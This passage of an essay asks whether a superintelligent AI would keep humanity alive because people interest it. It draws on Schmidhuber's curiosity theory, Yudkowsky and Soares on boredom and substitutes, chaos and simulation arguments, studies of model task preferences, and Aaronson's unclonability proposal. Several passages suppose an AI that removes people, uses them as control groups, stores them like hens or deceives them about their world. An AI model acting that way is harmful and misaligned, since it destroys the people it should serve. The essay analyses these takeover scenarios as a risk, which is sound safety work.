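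Alexander also doubts that the right kind of curiosity would be good for the people an AI kept. The AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He points out that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then returned to experiments that were much worse for the rats once they had found out. Schmidhuber's theory would not prevent this, because the machine's reward depends on how much it learns, regardless of what an experiment does to its subjects.

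### Humanity as a moving source

The best defense of the interest argument is that humanity keeps changing. The pattern in the table repeats, so a machine can finish learning it, but people go on inventing languages, sports, jokes and scientific theories. An AI that understood them perfectly well last year might have something new to learn this year.

Suppose an AI's error about people has fallen to 0.1 bits, and a year of cultural change pushes it back up to 0.5. The AI learns what has changed, brings its error back down to 0.1 and gets a reward of 0.4. If this happens every year, its total reward after ten years is 4.0, more than four times the most it could get from the pattern. The total has no limit as long as people keep changing in ways the AI can learn.

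This reply also gives a reason to leave people free. Captives, or workers who follow instructions from an earpiece, would probably invent much less than people who choose their own projects. A large population would probably invent more than a small one. Records don't contain inventions that nobody has made yet, and a simulation could supply them only if it could invent what people would have invented.

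Hughes and colleagues (2024) propose a precise version of the idea in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system open-ended to a particular observer if its output is both novel and learnable. Output is novel if, whenever the observer stopped learning, later output would become harder and harder for that observer to predict. To be learnable, it must become easier to predict as the observer sees more of the earlier output.

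Human culture seems to pass this test for human observers. Someone who had read everything published up to 1900 would find a newspaper from 1910 fairly easy to follow, one from 1950 harder, and one from 2000 harder still. If they then read everything published up to 1990, the newspaper from 2000 would make much more sense.

It is much less clear that our culture would interest a superintelligence in this way. If cultural change follows regular laws, a superintelligence could learn them and forecast much of what people would do next, so their inventions would no longer be novel to it. If cultural change depends on chance, the AI couldn't forecast it, but it could still find more to learn there than in coin tosses, because many human inventions begin with an accident and settle into a rule. Nobody in 1800 could have predicted the rules of basketball, but anyone who watches a few games can learn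 them and use them to predict a good deal of the next one. Even an observer that had already learned everything it could would have had to learn basketball when somebody invented it.

But it might not have had to learn very much. To an AI that already knew hundreds of sports, basketball could be like one more face, a familiar type with a few differences. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires new things to be harder to predict than the ones before. Human brains are not getting much bigger, although books, institutions and computers allow people to do more with them. An AI might find that human culture kept changing without becoming harder to predict. Culture would then not be open-ended, and an AI that wanted to keep learning would make less and less progress as each new fashion came to look like a variation on earlier ones.

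People living alongside the AI might also take many of their ideas from it, as people already do from language models. Some of what looked like new human culture would then be the AI's own work, and it would have little to learn from that.

The AI might also learn much faster than human culture changes. Suppose it takes the AI only a day to learn what a year of human culture has added. It gets its 0.4 that day and nothing from people for the other 364. A source that changed by the same amount every day would yield 146 a year (365 × 0.4). Other AIs could be such a source, which is roughly what Schmidhuber expects. The AI could still study humanity one day a year, since 0.4 is better than nothing and a day is very little of its time. But people need land, food and energy all year, and for the other 364 days the AI would be giving up whatever else it could have done with those resources.

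## Yudkowsky and Soares on boredom and better substitutes

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would want novelty for its own sake, whereas Schmidhuber expects powerful AIs to be curious, at least for a while. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a capable mind can do all the exploring it needs without enjoying it. They add that humans would still be in danger if an AI did enjoy novelty, because it could find better sources of it than people.

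### Learning without curiosity

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an intelligent AI would have to investigate the world but could do so without delighting in discovery. It could estimate how much a piece of information would help with its aims, and get it whenever that help outweighed the effort and resources required. They are responding to the claim that an AI without this delight would never learn anything new, and might even die because of some fact it hadn't bothered to find out.

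This is the value of information, and it depends on whether the answer could change what the agent does. Suppose a driver can take a main road, which takes 60 minutes, or a mountain road, which is equally likely to take 40 minutes or 100. Without more information, she takes the main road, because the mountain road averages 70. If she could phone ahead to check the mountain road, she would take it half the time and average 50 minutes, so the call is worth ten minutes to her. But if the mountain road always took at least 65 minutes, she would take the main road whatever she heard, and the call would be worth nothing even if she was curious.

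Some discoveries are hard to value in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who pokes at an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. They reply that human curiosity already follows a rough policy, which evolution shaped according to what had been worth investigating. People rush to investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, glance at a discoloured patch of ground, and feel no curiosity about whether their hand is still attached in the morning. An AI could learn from experience that oddities are sometimes worth investigating and set aside some time for them, without feeling any pleasure. It might also choose its subjects better than people do. For a long time people were content to explain lightning by Thor's anger, and students often find the far more useful mathematical explanation boring.

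### Levers and cheesecake

Boredom seems useful for a similar reason, because it stops people from repeating the first thing that works. They have to balance exploring (trying things to learn how good they are) against exploiting (using the best thing found so far). Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this trade-off with a row of levers that give unknown rewards, and too little time to pull them all.

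For example, suppose each lever always gives the same number of points, from one to six, set by a die roll. A player has ten pulls, and the first lever she tries gives four points. An untried lever gives 3.5 on average, so she can expect to lose half a point by trying one. But she can then use the better of the two levers for the remaining eight pulls. It will give 4.5 points on average, half a point more than the first lever, so she can expect to gain four points over those pulls. The best plan is therefore to try another lever.

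Suppose the second lever gives five points. On average, trying a third lever would lose her 1.5 points on that pull and gain her only a sixth of a point on each of the last seven. She does best to stop exploring and use all eight remaining pulls on the second lever.

| Pulls left | Best payoff so far | Value of trying a new lever | Cost of trying it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.5 | explore |
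| 8 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | repeat |
| 999 | 5 | 166 | 1.5 | explore |

With 999 pulls left, she should pass up a five and keep looking until she finds a six. That takes about six tries on average, and then she pulls that lever more than 900 times. A longer future justifies more exploring in total, but the exploring takes up a smaller share of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an extreme case of this, in which an AI wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible and can't work out the best recipe in advance. If it controlled a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind of cheesecake once. Once further improvements were negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care. They don't expect a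 real AI to have such a simple aim.

For a million years, the cheesecake eater would seem to love novelty, and anyone who tested it during that time could easily conclude that it would always want new things.

In both examples, the payoffs stay the same. If the levers' payoffs drifted, the best plan would include checking the other levers occasionally for as long as the game lasted. People change too, so an AI might have a lasting reason to monitor them if their actions could affect its aims. But it would only need to monitor them, and it could end that need by removing them.

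### Yudkowsky's defence of boredom

Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2009, in an essay called *In Praise of Boredom*. Boredom, sympathy and consciousness are the three human qualities he would least want the future to lose. People don't want to get bored with breathing or with thinking in general, but they do want to get bored with playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time. They want a steady supply of activities that teach them something, which is close to Schmidhuber's learning progress.

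Evolution may have given people a taste for novelty because it made their ancestors explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that every rational agent would come to want it too. An AI that wanted only paperclips would search hard for efficient methods at first, then less and less as the improvements got smaller. He also imagines an alien civilisation in which everyone plays the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, over and over.

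Aliens who got bored more easily than people would not help the interest argument either. Yudkowsky suggests that they might look at one day in one human's life and never bother with the rest of us. An AI would therefore need the right amount and the right kind of boredom to remain interested in humanity. He thinks that two species with similar versions of boredom might find each other's civilisations worth visiting, but that evolution might or might not produce that similarity.

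One reader objected that interest in familiar things grows back, so strawberries every six months may stay enjoyable. An AI with this kind of boredom could return to humans after a break, but it could also return to anything else it had once enjoyed.

### A taste for novelty from training

Yudkowsky and Soares think the cold calculation is the most likely outcome, but not a guaranteed one. They grant that large language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop instincts about exploration. They expect those instincts to differ from human curiosity, and they think an AI that started with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

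Another of their examples suggests that an AI might not give up a desire for novelty. They imagine an AI that wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It would refuse to start wanting happiness instead, even though it could foresee being happy with the change, because there would be fewer cubes. An AI that valued novelty for its own sake would have the same reason to keep valuing it, since changing would lead to less novelty. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they expect the pressure towards efficiency to apply to AIs that don't otherwise prefer the emotional way of learning. So the first part of their case depends a good deal on whether training produces that preference.

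### Do current models prefer novel tasks?

The most direct independent evidence comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 language models from ten providers. In each trial, a model chose between two tasks and then carried out its choice. In one experiment, the options were two versions of the same task, one exactly twice as much work as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).

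For tasks with equally long outputs, the models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This gap was bigger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second correlation could be due to chance. *Social Priors* (2026), which uses the same kind of choice, calls avoiding tedium the largest known preference in this line of research.

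Disliking tedium is not quite the same as liking novelty. A model that simply avoided mistakes might make similar choices, because sorting 160 words gives it many chances to make a checkable mistake, while a request for a metaphor has no wrong answer.

When Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything they wanted, the results looked more like Yudkowsky's aliens. Another language model labelled 336 of the 400 essays (84 per cent) "contemplative", and the models kept returning to subjects such as memory, attention and silence. A model that can't remember its earlier essays can't get tired of them, so this is weak evidence about boredom. But it suggests that a model can dislike sorting words and still have a rather narrow taste in subjects. The models varied more when they had tools and free time. Some drew fractals, one read astronomy news, and the more capable models covered more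 topics in a session.

Anthropic has run larger tests on its own Claude models. Its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a tournament of 3,600 tasks in which the model repeatedly chose between two tasks and completed the one it chose. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted its choices, and a second model's ratings of difficulty and novelty were strongly correlated (0.76). Mythos Preview had a particular preference for inventing languages. When Anthropic varied the task to find out why, the preference was just as strong for inventing new kinds of music, mathematics or ecosystems, but much weaker for making a simple list of vocabulary. Anthropic concluded that complexity and novelty attracted the model.

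In one case, Mythos Preview chose to design an art experience about an animal's sensory world rather than a cheap water filter. It considered the filter more useful but the artwork more captivating. This choice is hard to explain if the model explores only as a means to other aims.

The preference varies between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes tests that varied one feature of a task at a time. Opus 5 and the earlier Mythos 5 preferred tasks that were more "generative", which roughly means that they called more for making something, but the other models largely lacked this preference. All the models preferred medium difficulty to the extremes, much like the babies Schmidhuber describes. Between the extremes, Mythos 5 preferred the hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the easiest, and Opus 5 showed no clear preference. Models from one company differ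 this much, so it would be rash to predict what a superintelligence will like from any one of them.

It is also unclear what such tests measure. When Anthropic interviewed Opus 5 about its circumstances, the model warned in 96.9 per cent of its responses that its reports about itself were unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that this was also that model's most frequent worry. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a critical commentary on another Claude model's welfare assessment, suggests that the model had simply learned to give approved answers about itself.

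A model's choices are probably better evidence of its preferences than interviews, since it has to do the task it picks. In an independent assessment of Mythos Preview for Anthropic, Eleos AI Research found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it chose. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes a way to compare stated preferences with choices. Researchers first identify subjects that a model says it likes or keeps returning to, then let it choose freely between those subjects, neutral material and unpleasant material.

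But training can shape choices as well as statements. Wang and colleagues think many of the preferences they found were not deliberate products of training, since developers have every reason to want AIs that will do tedious work. They couldn't test this because they had no access to the models before that training.

On balance, the evidence supports Yudkowsky and Soares's concession. A mind can explore without enjoying it, but some current models behave as if they prefer novel tasks, apparently without anyone intending it. A defender of the interest argument could reasonably hope that a superintelligence trained by similar methods would have some taste for novelty. The second part of the case is about whether that taste would help humans.

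### From symmetrical to most symmetrical

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an AI that loves symmetry. They chose symmetry because people who hear that an AI values "truth" or "beauty" are tempted to assume it would behave well in other ways too.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a taste for symmetry might not keep humans, even though human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people make many car wheels, which are very symmetrical. They say the AI could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something more symmetrical, or turn human civilisation into factories that produced symmetrical objects more efficiently.

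They then suppose that the AI has an odd idea of symmetry, by which human bodies score extremely well. Even so, the people alive today are not the most symmetrical humans possible, and the AI could clone the most symmetrical person it found or engineer better ones. It also would not have to let them run around, because it could store more of them in a small space with few resources, much as factory farms do with hens. A love of symmetry would keep today's people alive and free only if the human form were the best one, today's people were the best examples of it, and freedom were the best way to keep them.

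In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to an AI's interest in humans. They expect an AI could build minds it found more fascinating than ours. If it cared only about history, it might keep people as records.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that Schmidhuber made this kind of mistake by expecting an AI that loved simplicity to love humans because humans are good at simplifying things. He didn't make that prediction in his 2017 and 2018 interviews. The criticism better fits Musk's comparison of humans with rocks.

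### Does the AI have to maximise?

That humans are interesting means only that they score well. The conclusion that an AI would replace them also depends on something else scoring higher and on the AI acting on the difference.

Suppose an AI gets 70 points a year from Earth with its present population, 90 with redesigned humans, and 100 with artificial minds. An AI that maximises its score chooses the artificial minds, and it would make the same choice if present-day humans gave it seven points instead of 70. Points lost in the changeover could make a difference, but not for long. If the AI lost 40 points once, the extra 30 points a year would make up for the loss in sixteen months.

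An AI might instead accept any score above 60 and stop looking for anything better. It would then leave humans alone, because they are already there and score high enough. If it wanted at least 80, it would replace them. Such an AI has no preference for humans as such, and if it had to fill an empty planet, it might pick anything that scored above 60.

The symmetry example also doesn't settle what an AI that loves variety would do. A second perfect cube is just as symmetrical as the first, so an AI that loves symmetry can repeat its best shape forever. But an AI that loves variety gets less from each copy, so it could maximise its score and still keep humans, as in the calculation about Musk's robots.

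### Two hundred wants

People usually want many things, and an AI might too. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one with 200 wants, none of them humanlike, such as satisfying a peculiar sense of symmetry and having computer code that uses memory elegantly. The AI adds these wants into a single score and chooses whatever it expects to score highest, so it is still maximising. They argue that any training that makes an AI use scarce resources efficiently will tend to make its wants add up this way.

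Suppose one of the 200 wants is novelty. If each extra unit of resources always did the same amount of good for a given want, the AI would put everything into the want with the best return, and novelty would probably get nothing. The AI would spread its resources across the wants if each had diminishing returns. For example, if all the wants mattered equally and the score for each was the logarithm of the resources spent on it, each would get 0.5 per cent of the resources.

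By Musk's figure for Earth's sunlight, a 0.5 per cent share of the Sun's output is about ten million times as much as Earth gets. So even an AI that wanted novelty only a little could easily leave humanity's sunlight alone.

But humans would still have to compete with every other source of novelty for that share, and the AI might also use Earth to satisfy its other 199 wants. An AI with many small wants is more likely to keep humans only if they are an efficient way to satisfy one of those wants. A want for humans themselves to live well would be different, since nothing else could satisfy it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and conclude that an AI has to care about people at least a little to keep them alive and well.

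An AI's preferences might also be inconsistent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no score can describe its preferences. Wang and colleagues looked for such cycles in models' choices between questions to answer, and found fewer in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). For choices between work tasks, the trend was weak and could easily have been chance once they excluded models that strongly favoured whichever option was listed first, or whichever was listed second. This is some support for the idea that more capable AIs have more consistent preferences, but it is far from showing that they would rebuild a planet for a slightly better score.

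The same team's questions also provide a small test of substitutes. The team gathered 180 questions that people had asked on the website Quora and added 20 artificial ones, designed to draw out the kind of writing the models produced when left to themselves. Nearly every model liked the artificial questions best, often by a wide margin. The test favoured the substitutes because the researchers had built them to match the models' tastes, but a superintelligence choosing its own entertainment could also build substitutes to match its tastes.

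Human questions did better in Anthropic's tournament. The tasks Mythos Preview rated highest included helping a worried owner understand an old dog's blood tests and advising an employee who had found evidence of fraud in a drug trial. Neither problem is especially novel. The model may have picked them because somebody needed help. If so, its choices are evidence of something closer to concern for people than interest in them.

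## The argument that humans cannot be simulated or copied

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI could find or build a better substitute for people. *AI Needs Us?*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that it couldn't. The essay supposes that a superintelligence wants to learn as much as possible, and concludes that it would keep humanity alive because it couldn't learn everything about humans from a model of them. Any model leaves things out, as even a very detailed map of a city does, and a model of humanity that left out nothing would be a second humanity.

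### Size, speed and starting points

The argument relies on three ideas from mathematics and computer science: Kolmogorov complexity, computational irreducibility and chaos. Each describes a real difficulty in simulating people. An AI with enough memory and computing power could overcome the first two, but chaos could still prevent it from simulating people accurately.

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they contain no pattern and the program has to list them all. The author suggests that a human life may be like the coin tosses, with no full description shorter than the life itself. That would make a copy large but not impossible, just as a file of random bits can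 be copied to another disk even though it can't be compressed.

Computational irreducibility is Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to go through every step. A clock is reducible, because anyone can work out where its hands will be in a thousand hours without waiting. The author thinks human society is probably irreducible. But an AI could go through the steps on a faster machine. If it simulated human life a thousand times faster than people live it, it would see the results of a century in about five weeks.

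In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome. The essay's example is billiards. To predict the ninth collision between the balls, a physicist has to allow for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and to predict the fifty-sixth, she has to allow for every elementary particle in the universe. Even if an AI knew all the rules and had a computer of any speed, its forecast would fail if its first measurements were slightly wrong.

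### Fifty steps of a chaotic rule

The logistic map is a simple chaotic rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then roughly 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02.

Suppose a forecaster knows the rule perfectly but has the starting number wrong by 10⁻¹⁵. The error doubles at each step on average. After ten steps it is about a thousand times larger, which is still tiny. After 50 steps it is about 10¹⁵ times larger (2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵), so it is as large as the whole range from 0 to 1, and the forecast is useless. A measurement a million times more precise would extend the forecast by only 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

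The doubling follows from trigonometry. If we write x as sin²θ, the rule turns it into 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. The value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). The forecaster can therefore use this formula for step 50 without calculating the first 49, but she still can't make the forecast because she doesn't know θ precisely enough.

However, she can predict exactly how often the numbers will fall in any given range in the long run. For almost every starting value, the repeated doubling spreads the angles evenly, so x spends a fraction (2/π) arcsin √a of its time below any value a. It is below 0.1 about 20.5 per cent of the time, above 0.9 equally often, and between 0.45 and 0.55 only 6.4 per cent of the time. Anyone can check these figures by running the rule from a different start.

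An AI might want to know how creatures like us behave, or what the particular people alive now will do next. A simulation may serve very well for the first purpose. It would soon drift away from real events, but that wouldn't matter, because the AI would have another example of human history. Chaos probably affects even who is born, since a brief delay in a couple's evening can change which child they conceive. After a generation or two, a simulation that began as an exact copy of today's world would contain different people, but they would still fall in love, start companies and argue about politics in recognisably human ways.

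If the AI wants to know what these particular people will do, a simulation helps only up to a point, and after that it has to watch the people themselves. This is the part of the essay's argument that holds up, but it applies only to an AI that cares about the answer. Curiosity of Schmidhuber's kind wouldn't be enough, because it gives no reward for errors that learning can't remove. The AI would need a lasting interest in these particular people, something like a father's interest in his own daughter, which an accurate account of daughters in general wouldn't satisfy.

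### Pi, relics and calibration

One reader of the essay replied that the digits of pi are inexhaustible too. More of them can be known only by computing them, so by the same reasoning the AI would build ever larger computers, perhaps out of the atoms in human bodies. The author answered that a superintelligence must value learning about increasingly complex things, and would therefore prefer humanity to pi. Kolmogorov complexity supports ranking humanity above pi, since a short program can print any number of pi's digits. But random noise scores higher than either, so an AI that valued this kind of complexity might replace people with noise, as in Alexander's scenario.

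A reader also argued that things created to be interesting would be more interesting than relics like humanity, which is much like Yudkowsky and Soares's objection about substitutes. But the reader made an exception for purposes that refer to humanity or the past. The father's interest falls under this exception because he wants to know about his daughter, so a more remarkable young woman is no substitute.

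The essay also considers whether statistics about people might be good enough for the AI. It accepts that they would be for routine matters, but says that rare events and outliers often determine what happens in complex systems. A simulation can contain rare events too. In the logistic map, x falls below 0.001 about 2 per cent of the time, and the forecaster knows this even though she can't say when it will happen. With people, the AI wouldn't start with the correct rule. It would have to check its simulation against real people, as another discussion of the essay points out, and a simulation that was right about ordinary people might be wrong about exceptional ones.

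An AI that wanted to check the common patterns of human behaviour could do so with a small reserve of people. By the usual formula for opinion polls, a random sample of about 9,600 is enough to estimate any percentage to within one point, 95 per cent of the time. But if one person in a million has some quality that interests the AI, a group of 9,600 will most likely contain nobody like that, whereas eight billion people include about 8,000. So an interest in outliers is a better reason to keep a large population than an interest in typical behaviour.

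Even then, the AI might need the originals only for a while. One commenter thought that it would have no use for humans once it had calibrated its simulations successfully. Another suggestion was that it might run "physical simulations", with real people living on thousands of planets under an artificial sky. That would keep people alive, but without letting them know the truth about their situation. (The essay also raises the worry that ending an accurate simulation could mean killing conscious beings, but this would deter only an AI that cared about them.)

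### How well can anyone predict people now?

Whether a simulation could replace people depends partly on how predictable people are. Existing tests involve models far weaker than a superintelligence, so they can't establish how well one could predict us. They do show which things about people are easier to predict, as long as we compare each score with what a simple guess would have achieved.

The Fragile Families Challenge, which reported its results in 2020, shows why the accuracy of predictions should be compared with that of a simple guess. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes how 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes that the organisers had held back. One was eviction, which only 6 per cent of the families in the training data had experienced. Someone who knew nothing about those families could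 have been right 94 per cent of the time by predicting "no eviction" for all of them. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) say in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that predictions of how people's lives will go can still be "surprisingly inaccurate", despite advances in AI. They interviewed 40 families from a decades-long study to find out why.

Opinions are easier to predict than events. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives for around two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview and survey answers in turn, except the answers it had to predict, and told it to imitate that person. An early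 version of this work in 2024 reported a score of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a large survey of American attitudes. This score is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later.

The team has since rerun the tests with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. It chose the same answer as the real person 72.8 per cent of the time, while the participants agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. The ratio of the two, about 92 per cent, overstates how well the model simulated individuals, because choosing the most common answer to every question would have scored 59.3 per cent. Measured from that baseline, the simulation covered about two-thirds of the distance to the participants' own consistency (13.5 points out of 20.2).

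Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. The studies had 1,784 participants and covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's answer, relative to the range of the scale. If the person chose 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833.

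The twins averaged 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629 and the same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person. Giving the model just 14 demographic facts, such as age, religion and income, raised its score to 0.746, so the hundreds of other answers made no significant difference by this measure. They helped more in telling people apart. The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20 with all the answers and 0.145 with demographics alone, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation between people.

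| Test | Simulation | Guess that ignores the individual | The same people two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, answers right (Park and colleagues) | 72.8% | 59.3% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits, average error on a 1–5 scale (Park and colleagues) | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Economic games, average error on a 0–1 scale (Park and colleagues) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| New studies, closeness score out of 1 (Peng and colleagues) | 0.748 | 0.734 | – |

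The results of the economic games are the hardest to reconcile with the view that an interview captures a person. The simulation did slightly worse than guessing that every player would make the average choice. Park and colleagues found that it played too rationally, and that more information about the players did not correct this. People may describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act when money is at stake.

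Other tests suggest that groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a laptop, built without interviews or records of individuals. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, against about half for random guesses. On new questions from familiar families of surveys, about 4.5 per cent of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6 per cent if the national figures had been used for every group.

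*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) used people's earlier survey answers in the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch study, to simulate their later ones. The simulations matched the overall distribution of answers better than they matched individuals, and did worst on rare or subjective responses. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models could predict people's scores on personality questionnaires. Many of the models got a low average error by keeping their predictions close to typical scores, which does little to distinguish one person from another.

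These results fit the distinction between creatures like us and these particular people, and the difficulty with rare responses supports the essay's point about outliers. But most of the failures should not be blamed on chaos, since a better model or more relevant information often helps. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' answers as well, its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose to 75.2 per cent. The fact that people change their minds does not limit prediction to 79.5 per cent either. Someone who answers A 80 per cent of the time and B otherwise will give the same answer twice only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a forecaster who always predicts A will be right 80 per cent of the time.

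An AI can also learn what an individual thinks from surprisingly little material. When Park and colleagues removed 80 per cent of each interview, the accuracy of simulations that used interviews alone fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Simulations based on demographics scored 60.4 per cent, so a fifth of the interview gave about three-quarters of the improvement over demographics. An AI that mainly wanted to know people's opinions might soon have no more need for them.

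None of these studies tests whether a simulated society would invent what a real one does, which matters more for the idea of humanity as a changing source of novelty. A model can also predict behaviour without explaining it. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues present what they call a foundation model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it includes no mechanism for how people think. An AI with a model like this might still be curious about the mechanism. But if the mechanism is much the same in everyone, the AI could study a few brains and wouldn't need billions of people.

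### Scott Aaronson's proposal

The makers of an AI could try to teach it to value whatever it can't copy, instead of hoping that it will find people interesting. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, suggested this in a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*.

Aaronson began with art. He had used AI to make poems and pictures, some of them good, but never wanted to hang one on his wall, because he knew he could click a button and get a thousand others just as good. A digital AI can be rewound and run again, so it never really commits itself to one work, whereas a human artist has a limited life and nobody can return her to the moment before she chose one work out of many.

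Aaronson proposed using training and standing instructions to give AIs a "new religion" based on this difference. An AI would look for creative and intelligent beings that can't be cleanly copied or backed up. It would not destroy them, enslave them or convert them into digital versions against their will. It would let them live in peace and reproduce, give each as much autonomy as it could, and defer to their wishes whenever possible. Governments would require all AIs to have this religion until somebody solved AI safety in another way.

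This argument is far more favorable to humans than most versions of the interest argument. It covers every person, not only unusual ones, and explicitly includes freedom. But it depends on the claim that humans are impossible to copy.

### Why some things can't be copied

Aaronson bases this possibility on quantum mechanics. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in state 0, state 1 or a combination of both. No machine can perfectly copy a qubit in an unknown state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem.

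To see why, imagine a machine that is supposed to copy any qubit. Given a 0, it produces 00, and given a 1, it produces 11. In quantum mechanics, what the machine does to 0 and 1 determines what it does to any combination of them, so given an equal combination of 0 and 1, it must produce an equal combination of 00 and 11. But two separate copies of the original would be an equal combination of 00, 01, 10 and 11. If we measured both qubits, those from the machine would always match, whereas true copies would match only half the time. The machine therefore fails to copy this qubit, even though it copies 0 and 1 perfectly.

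Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement generally reveals only part of the state and destroys the rest. Quantum teleportation can move the state elsewhere, but it destroys the original. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary digital information, and anyone who already knows a qubit's state can prepare another like it.

Aaronson considered what this might mean for people in an earlier essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Everything that makes someone who they are might be stored in their neurons and the connections between them, and the quantum events underneath might be irrelevant noise. In that case, an advanced enough scanner could copy a person. Alternatively, a true copy might have to be accurate down to the molecules, and then the no-cloning theorem would rule it out.

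On the molecular view, people might also be unpredictable in a stronger sense than a fair coin, whose odds are known. Aaronson suggests that particles have been travelling in unknown quantum states since shortly after the Big Bang, and that some of them reach our brains. They might affect the channels that control whether neurons fire, and eventually tip a decision. An observer who didn't know the particles' states couldn't give reliable odds on that decision, which is what economists call Knightian uncertainty.

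### Brains, weather and violins

Aaronson presents this as speculation. He accepts that the relevant level for thinking, as opposed to personal identity, is almost certainly the neurons. If so, an AI could build a mind that thought and talked very much like a particular person, even if the no-cloning theorem prevented it from recreating that same person. Such a mind would be enough for an AI that wanted to know how humans behave.

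People could also be impossible to forecast for long without quantum effects, since the logistic map shows that chaos and imperfect measurements are enough to prevent long-range forecasts. If the quantum hypothesis were true, no observer, however intelligent, could overcome this limit with better instruments. That would be a significant discovery, but Aaronson doesn't claim that anyone has made it.

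A reader of the talk raised a further difficulty with the idea that tiny physical details make a person who they are. Someone remains the same person after losing a couple of neurons, the reader argued, so a copy accurate to within a couple of neurons should count as the same person. Aaronson answered that if nobody can make a new violin that sounds like a Stradivarius, then the violins are impossible to copy, even though a scratched one is still a Stradivarius. The reader replied that if the scratch makes no difference, a maker needs to be accurate only to the level of scratches. That seems right in principle, so Aaronson's argument works only if even this much accuracy is out of reach. It may be out of reach for today's violin makers, but nobody knows whether it would be for a superintelligence copying brains.

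A storm is chaotic, and no one can copy or rewind it, so an AI that valued only these qualities would have to protect storms too. A reader of the 2024 talk raised a similar worry about bacteria. Aaronson replied that he values a "well-marbled" combination, in which intelligent behaviour and physical unclonability are hard to separate. Storms and bacteria don't qualify because they aren't intelligent enough. A digital AI that gets random numbers from a lava lamp doesn't qualify either, because it would behave just as intelligently without the lamp.

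This answer makes intelligence part of the test, and the AI would have to decide how much is enough. A commenter on the 2013 essay asked about his dog, whose brain is presumably as sensitive to small physical events as his own. Most people would say the dog has some intelligence, but few would defer to its wishes whenever possible. A superintelligence might see a similar gap between itself and us. The AI could also make new beings that passed the test. In the same talk, Aaronson mentions Geoffrey Hinton's idea of running AIs on noisy analogue hardware, which would make them hard to copy too.

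### Vanessa Kosoy's objection

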